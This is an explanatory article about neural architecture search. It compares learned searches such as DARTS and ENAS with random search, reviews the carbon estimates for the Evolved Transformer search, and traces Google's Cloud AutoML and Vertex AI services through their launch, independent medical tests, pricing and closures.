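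Blending every operation also takes a lot of memory, so DARTS searches with a network of 8 cells and then builds the final one with 20. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained each of 32 random designs with different numbers of cells and found a tau of only 0.54 between the rankings. Some designs moved by up to 18 places.

### Learned search against chance

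The simplest way to test a learned search is to compare it with random search, which draws many designs at random, scores them and keeps the best. Zoph and Le made this comparison on the Penn Treebank and found that their controller did better, both for the best cell and for the average of the top cells.

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* repeated the test on CIFAR-10. With equal computing, the controller's best network was just over one percentage point more accurate than random search's best after 20 passes through the data. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues noted that this gap was smaller than in the original work, and concluded that their search space was "well-constructed" and that random search was hard to beat. The gap was measured on small, briefly trained networks, so it is weak evidence of how finished ones would compare.

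For the cheaper methods, the early comparisons were unfair to chance. *DARTS* set its result on CIFAR-10 against the best of 24 random designs, and Pham and colleagues used a single random design. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, in two versions:

- With early stopping, the program trains many random designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long and repeats. It tried more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on the Penn Treebank.
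- With weight sharing, the program trains one shared set of weights by switching on a different random design for each small batch of data. It then scores thousands of random designs with those weights and trains the best one from scratch.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 5 | 55.7 | 2 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 | 55.9 | 2 |
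| Random search, weight sharing | 2.85% | 9.7 | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03% | 9 | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search, as published with DARTS | 3.29% | 4 | 59.4 | 2 |

The GPU-days include choosing between the results of several searches, which is why DARTS comes to five on CIFAR-10 rather than four.

Random search with shared weights came within a tenth of a point of DARTS on images and slightly beat it on language. The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Li and Talwalkar tuned their random search step by step until it did about this well, and the table shows their best run. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 the average error was 2.92%, and a second run on the Penn Treebank scored 56.5. But luck affects learned searches just as much, and most papers reported only one run. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found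 that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In a harsher test, Yu and colleagues ran each search ten times and compared the designs it chose with designs drawn at random, one per run. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.44% accuracy, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.79% and NAO, a method that learns to predict accuracy, 96.86%. On the Penn Treebank, the random designs averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1, better than DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0) and about the same as ENAS (59.9).

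They concluded that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling. That seems too strong for images, where their tests gave p-values of 0.01 or less for ENAS and NAO. These two searches probably improved results, but by less than half a point.

Yang and colleagues tested more widely, with eight methods on five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they compared eight searched designs with eight random ones from the same search space, trained in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the gains from searching ranged from −0.48% to 0.74% of the random designs' accuracy. The searched designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations, and only one method, PDARTS, beat the random designs on all five datasets. On the other four datasets, they mostly reused settings chosen for CIFAR-10. This may have hurt some methods, but a tool meant for non-experts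 should work without much retuning.

### Why random designs did so well

Random search depends on how common good designs are, and the size of the search space doesn't matter. If one design in a hundred is good enough, the chance that $n$ random draws include at least one is

$$1-0.99^{n}.$$

The chance of drawing at least one design from the top 1% at random is 21% with 24 draws, 95% with 300 and 99.9% with 700. So a search space with 10^18 designs can be easy to search if its builders have filled it with good ones. The program still has to identify the good designs it draws, and early stopping and shared weights help with this.

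Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 97.03%. A search that picked the best of the 214 would gain only about half a percentage point over the average random pick. Retraining a design from a different random start changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39, so noise accounted for much of the apparent ranking.

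They then replaced the operations available to the search with deliberately poor ones, including 11×11 convolutions, and the scores shifted by only 0.18 points. The layout of repeated cells and their connections, which people had fixed in advance, mattered more than the operations the search chose. Training mattered even more. Standard techniques, such as longer training and stronger image distortion, improved random designs by over three points.

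Defenders of learned search accept that random search is a strong competitor but say it is inefficient. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, points out that random search can find any good design given enough computing, but that other studies found it slower than guided methods. The best evidence that it is less efficient comes from Real and colleagues, who ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search, and evolution was the fastest early on. At about 3,150 GPU-days each, the 15 runs would have taken about 47,000 GPU-days, so few other groups could have checked the result.

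Learned search can also help more where designs differ more in quality. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared 20 designs from a trained controller with 20 random ones on a harder task, labelling every part of a picture. The controller's designs scored reliably higher. In NASBench-101, the average design is 90.9% accurate and the best is 95.1%, so a search has plenty of room to help. Yu and colleagues estimated that ENAS had only a 7% chance of beating random search there when it used shared weights, but a 90% chance when its controller was given the designs' true accuracies.

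This result suggests that the controller worked and that its poor results came from unreliable scores, which were produced with little computing. The searches of 2016 and 2017 used far more computing and produced reliable scores, which do let a controller beat chance. However, the search spaces that researchers used left little room for improvement. This counts against Dean's suggestion, at least for the methods of the time, because the computing had not replaced the experts. They had moved from designing networks to designing search spaces and training recipes, and most of the accuracy came from that work.

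### The carbon dispute

The size of these searches also raised concerns about emissions. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that the search for the Evolved Transformer, Google's machine-modified version of the Transformer, emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 284 tonnes. They compared this with the lifetime emissions of five cars, including fuel, and the press widely repeated the comparison.

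David Patterson and colleagues, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), recalculated the figure from Google's own records and got 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. There were two sources of error:

- Strubell and colleagues had taken the total number of training steps in the search and assumed that each step took as long as it would for a full-size model. The search had actually used much smaller stand-ins. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high.
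- They had also assumed ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre. Google had used its own, more efficient chips in a more efficient data centre, which accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

Patterson's co-authors included Dean, Le and David So, who had led the Evolved Transformer work, so they were not neutral. The lower figure is still the one to use for this search, because they had the records, while the outside team had to work from a published paper that did not make it obvious that the search used small models.

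It does not apply to the 2016 search, which used far more computing on older chips. The type of GPU that Zoph and Le used is rated at 235 watts, so 537,600 GPU-hours at full power would use about 126 megawatt-hours. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity at the time, that would emit roughly 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

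## From Cloud AutoML to Vertex AI: what customers got

Few companies could have paid for the architecture searches of 2016 and 2017. In January 2018 Google began offering Cloud AutoML, a much cheaper service that trains a model on a customer's own labelled data. Doctors with no coding experience later built working image classifiers with it. But most customers probably never got a new architecture. Google sold full architecture search as a separate service and recommended it only to companies that already had a machine-learning team.

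### The launch of AutoML Vision

Google announced the first product, AutoML Vision, on 17 January 2018. According to Google's launch post, *Cloud AutoML*, customers uploaded pictures through a drag-and-drop web page, the service trained a model on them, and customers deployed the model on Google's servers. Their own software could then send it new pictures to classify. *Google Wants Businesses to Use Its A.I. to ‘See’ and Sort Photos* (Vanian, 2018) gives the example of a shoe shop that uploads photographs of shoes and labels the things it wants recognised, such as laces. Customers could also have Google's staff label the pictures.

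Google promised a simple model in minutes and one ready for production "in as little as a day". Customers had to apply for access. Google had no list price yet, and Vanian reported that it would agree on a price with each customer.

Google already sold a ready-made image recognition service, but it used the same general categories for every customer. The early testers wanted their own categories. Urban Outfitters was trying to tag clothes by pattern and neckline, Disney was labelling products in its online shop by character, and the Zoological Society of London hoped to sort millions of camera-trap pictures by species. A custom model made sense for all three, but they involved fairly ordinary photographs and didn't obviously require a new kind of network.

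The launch post's only evidence of quality is a statement that AutoML Vision made fewer mistakes than "generic ML APIs" on public datasets such as ImageNet and CIFAR. Google gave no figures. The comparison also favors AutoML Vision, because a model trained on a dataset's own categories should beat a general service that wasn't. A comparison with a standard network that an engineer had adapted in the usual way would have been more useful. A Google spokesperson declined to tell Vanian how AutoML Vision compared with services from Amazon and Microsoft.

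### Transfer learning against architecture search

Google said AutoML Vision used two techniques, transfer learning and neural architecture search. Transfer learning starts with a network already trained on similar data and adjusts its weights for the new task. Google did not explain how the service combined the two techniques. It also did not say whether the service searched for a new architecture for each customer or gave every customer a network that Google had already found.

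This matters because the two are hard to combine. The teaching group fast.ai called them opposite approaches, and Fast Forward Labs took the same view in its 2018 newsletter article *Automated Machine Learning*.

Transfer learning works because similar problems share features. A network trained on a million photographs has learned to detect edges, corners and textures, which appear in pictures of both shoes and elephants. But the learned weights are only useful in the network that learned them. If a program rearranges the layers, it has to train the new network from scratch, which takes far more pictures than most customers have. Searching for a new architecture for every dataset also makes sense only if each dataset has one that suits it much better than the standard ones, and in 2018 there was little evidence of that.

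The conflict goes away if only a few people do the searching. A laboratory can find a good architecture once, train it on a large dataset and publish it with its weights for anyone to adapt. Google's researchers had already found and trained one such network, NASNet. A customer who adapts it benefits from architecture search without running a search. That is a good product, but it differs from what Pichai described in 2017.

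Fast Forward Labs did accept that Pichai's version was possible. It suggested that architecture search in 2018 might be where deep learning had been before graphics processors made it affordable. If so, "everyone designing neural nets for their particular needs" could become realistic.

AutoML Vision probably relied mostly on transfer learning. A service that returns a simple model in minutes cannot be running a search on the scale of NASNet's. A later medical paper, *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals*, also suggests this. An ophthalmologist with no coding experience trained classifiers on Google's service and on a rival from Amazon, and the training started from pre-trained models. However, Livia Faes and colleagues, who tested Google's service in 2019, described it as an architecture search framework that developed a network automatically,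 so it seems even careful users could not tell how the service built their models.

### Independent tests

Faes and colleagues published their test in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Two physicians with no deep learning experience spent ten hours teaching themselves the basics and then built the models, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*. They used Google AutoML, according to *Automated Deep Learning in Healthcare*. They trained it on five public datasets: photographs of the retina, cross-sectional scans of the retina, images of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children, and chest X-rays of adults.

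Models with only two answers to choose from caught between 73% and 97% of the diseased cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI helps physicians with no coding experience create automated tools* reported that all the models were as accurate as ones developed by professionals, except the one that had to identify many different conditions in adult chest X-rays.

The physicians also tried a skin-lesion model on pictures from a different collection, in Edinburgh, where it caught only 49% of the cases. The architecture probably had little to do with this failure, since networks designed by people also tend to get worse when the camera, the patients or the mix of diseases changes. The physicians still had to choose representative pictures, with only ten hours of study to prepare them.

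Later tests have the same weakness. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* reports on a model built on Vertex AI, the platform that absorbed Cloud AutoML in 2021. The model correctly classified 91% of the retinal photographs showing glaucoma that needed a specialist and 94% of the others. Nobody on the team wrote machine-learning code, laid out a network or chose hyperparameters. But the test photographs came from the same dataset as the training photographs, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in another clinic.

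In *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a Vertex AI model sorted 200 brain scan images into five rare neurological diseases without error, but this result may overstate its ability to recognise the diseases. The researchers had removed exact duplicates, but they could not confirm that the training and test images came from different patients. Neighbouring slices of one scan look almost identical, so the model may have recognised patients from the training images instead of the diseases.

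In *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), one of the larger comparisons on tables of data, such as sales records, Nick Erickson, Jonas Mueller and colleagues at Amazon tested their free tool, AutoGluon, against Google's AutoML Tables and four other tools on 50 prediction tasks. They found AutoGluon faster, more reliable and much more accurate. Amazon competes with Google in cloud computing, so the results deserve some caution, although anyone can download AutoGluon and repeat the tests. AutoGluon trains many kinds of model and combines their predictions in layers, putting little effort into searching for one best model.

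### What it cost to use

By 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI pricing* listed fixed training prices of $3.465 an hour for image models and $21.252 an hour for tabular ones. After Google renamed the platform in April 2026, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* listed the same rates. It also stated that charges had not changed from the older AutoML products, except that some cheaper prediction options were no longer available.

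Training is often the smaller part of the bill. Keeping an image classifier deployed so it can answer requests at any time costs $1.375 an hour, even if nobody uses it. That comes to $990 for a 30-day month, the same as 286 hours of training. Customers who can wait for results can send images in batches and pay only for processing time, at $2.222 an hour. For a small business, the cost of running a model was probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of training it.

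### Closures and a new name

By August 2018 Google also had AutoML products for text and translation in beta, and it added video and tables in 2019. In May 2021 it brought most of these together in Vertex AI, a single platform for building and running machine-learning models. It kept the older stand-alone services open for about three more years and then began to close some of the new versions too. Google Cloud gives these dates:

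| Type of data | Old service closed | Version on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 31 July 2024 | No closing date |
| Tables | 24 July 2024 | No closing date |
| Video | 31 July 2024 | Closed 31 July 2025 |
| Text | 7 August 2024 | Training ended 15 September 2024, closed 15 June 2025 |

Some customers had to move twice. Google told users of the old video service to switch to Vertex AI, then declared the Vertex AI version obsolete on the day it closed the old one. Less than six weeks after closing the old text service, Google also stopped its users from training new text models on Vertex AI.

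Google Cloud now directs text and video customers to Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. Someone who wants to sort complaints by topic can describe the topics in a prompt, without training a model. If that isn't accurate enough, they can fine-tune Gemini on their own examples. Fine-tuning is transfer learning from a far larger starting network, and the customer has no influence over the architecture. So for text and video, Google moved further from the idea that each customer needs their own network.

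Google renamed Vertex AI as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents* (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026) called the renamed platform "the evolution of Vertex AI". The announcement is about agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, and does not mention AutoML. The table of new names in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) lists it as Agent Platform AutoML. The entry still covers video, which Google had closed almost nine months earlier.

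Google was still selling image and tabular training in late 2026. Google Cloud listed prices for both in September, and its release notes up to 23 November included no plan to close either. Most entries from those months concern language models and agents, so Google seems to be maintaining AutoML without developing it much.

### Architecture search as a product

Google sells architecture search on a customer's own data. For tables, it is part of Tabular Workflows, a more configurable form of AutoML. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Tabular Workflows pricing* gives the example of a 110-megabyte table that takes 48 minutes of tuning and 12 minutes of training. The listed items add up to $29.03, although the page gives the total as $27.03. In another example, a 1.84-terabyte table takes 20 hours of tuning and training and costs $1,544.03.

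Architecture search makes more sense for tables than for photographs. Two companies' tables rarely have the same columns, so a network trained on one is of little use for the other, and transfer learning loses most of its advantage. But 48 minutes allows only a small search, and "tuning" can include hyperparameters as well as the architecture.

Google came closest to the 2017 promise with a separate service, Neural Architecture Search, which it sold on Vertex AI and kept after the renaming. Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search* describes a method much like Zoph and Le's, in which a controller learns from briefly trained candidate networks. The reward can include speed and memory as well as accuracy, which helps a company that needs a network to run on a particular phone or camera. After about 2,000 trials the rewards level off, and the customer fully trains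 the ten best designs.

The service trains each candidate separately, without sharing weights between them. Google Cloud justifies this on grounds of convenience, saying that adapting a weight-sharing system to a new task takes months, while a customer can adapt this service in a day or two. Weight sharing also ranks candidates poorly, but Google Cloud doesn't give that as a reason.

For an average customer with their own search space, Google Cloud estimates these costs:

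| Stage | Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a short test for candidates | About as much training as 12 full models | Not given | $2,880 |
| Search | 2,000 trials of 1.5 hours on two GPUs | 6,000 | $7,400 |
| Full training | Ten models for four days on two GPUs | 1,920 | $2,400 |
| Total | | | $12,680 |

Running ten trials at a time, the search takes 12.5 days. It uses 6,000 GPU-hours, or 250 GPU-days, which is about a ninetieth of what Zoph and Le used for images, though on newer chips. Repeating the search for MnasNet, a published image network for phones, costs about $23,000. A customer who only wants to see the method work can run 25 trials for about $185, but Google Cloud calls this a "toy run" that proves nothing about the final accuracy.

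The price had fallen a long way by the time Google sold the method, but the need for expertise had not. Google Cloud calls the service "an experimentation tool" and warns customers not to expect a good result from simply bringing their data. It advises against using the service with little training data or very rare classes, which rules out many small businesses. It also says customers should first try conventional methods such as hyperparameter tuning, and have an in-house team that knows which parts of an architecture are worth varying.

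Google supplies some ready-made search spaces, mainly for vision, but most users have to write their own, connect it to their training code and define the reward. Google Cloud estimates that a team that can do this saves at least six months of engineering time. If the estimate is right, that would easily justify spending $12,680, but the people who save the time are specialists.

### Hundreds of thousands of developers

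The period in Pichai's forecast ended between May 2020 and May 2022. Testing the forecast properly would require a count of the developers who had designed networks by then, which the launch post doesn't provide. Its only figure, "more than 10,000 businesses", covers customers of all Google's cloud AI services, including the ready-made ones, and dates from the day Google announced AutoML Vision.

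The result also depends on what counts as designing. Someone who trains a classifier on AutoML Vision gets new weights fitted to their own pictures. Hundreds of thousands of developers had quite plausibly trained a custom model in this sense by 2022, since free software also made transfer learning easy. That would satisfy the looser wording Pichai used on stage, but not his written forecast, which was about designing networks.

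On the stricter reading, Google's search service almost certainly fell far short. If 200,000 developers had each run one search at the average cost of $12,680, they would have spent about $2.5 billion, or 13% of Google Cloud's 2021 revenue of $19.2 billion. A search for tables costs far less, and on a generous reading its users could count, though they may never see the architecture it picks. Developers could also have run a method such as DARTS themselves with only a few GPU-days of compute. But they would have needed to understand the code and the search space, and a developer who can do that is already close to being one of the specialists whose work Pichai wanted to open up to others.
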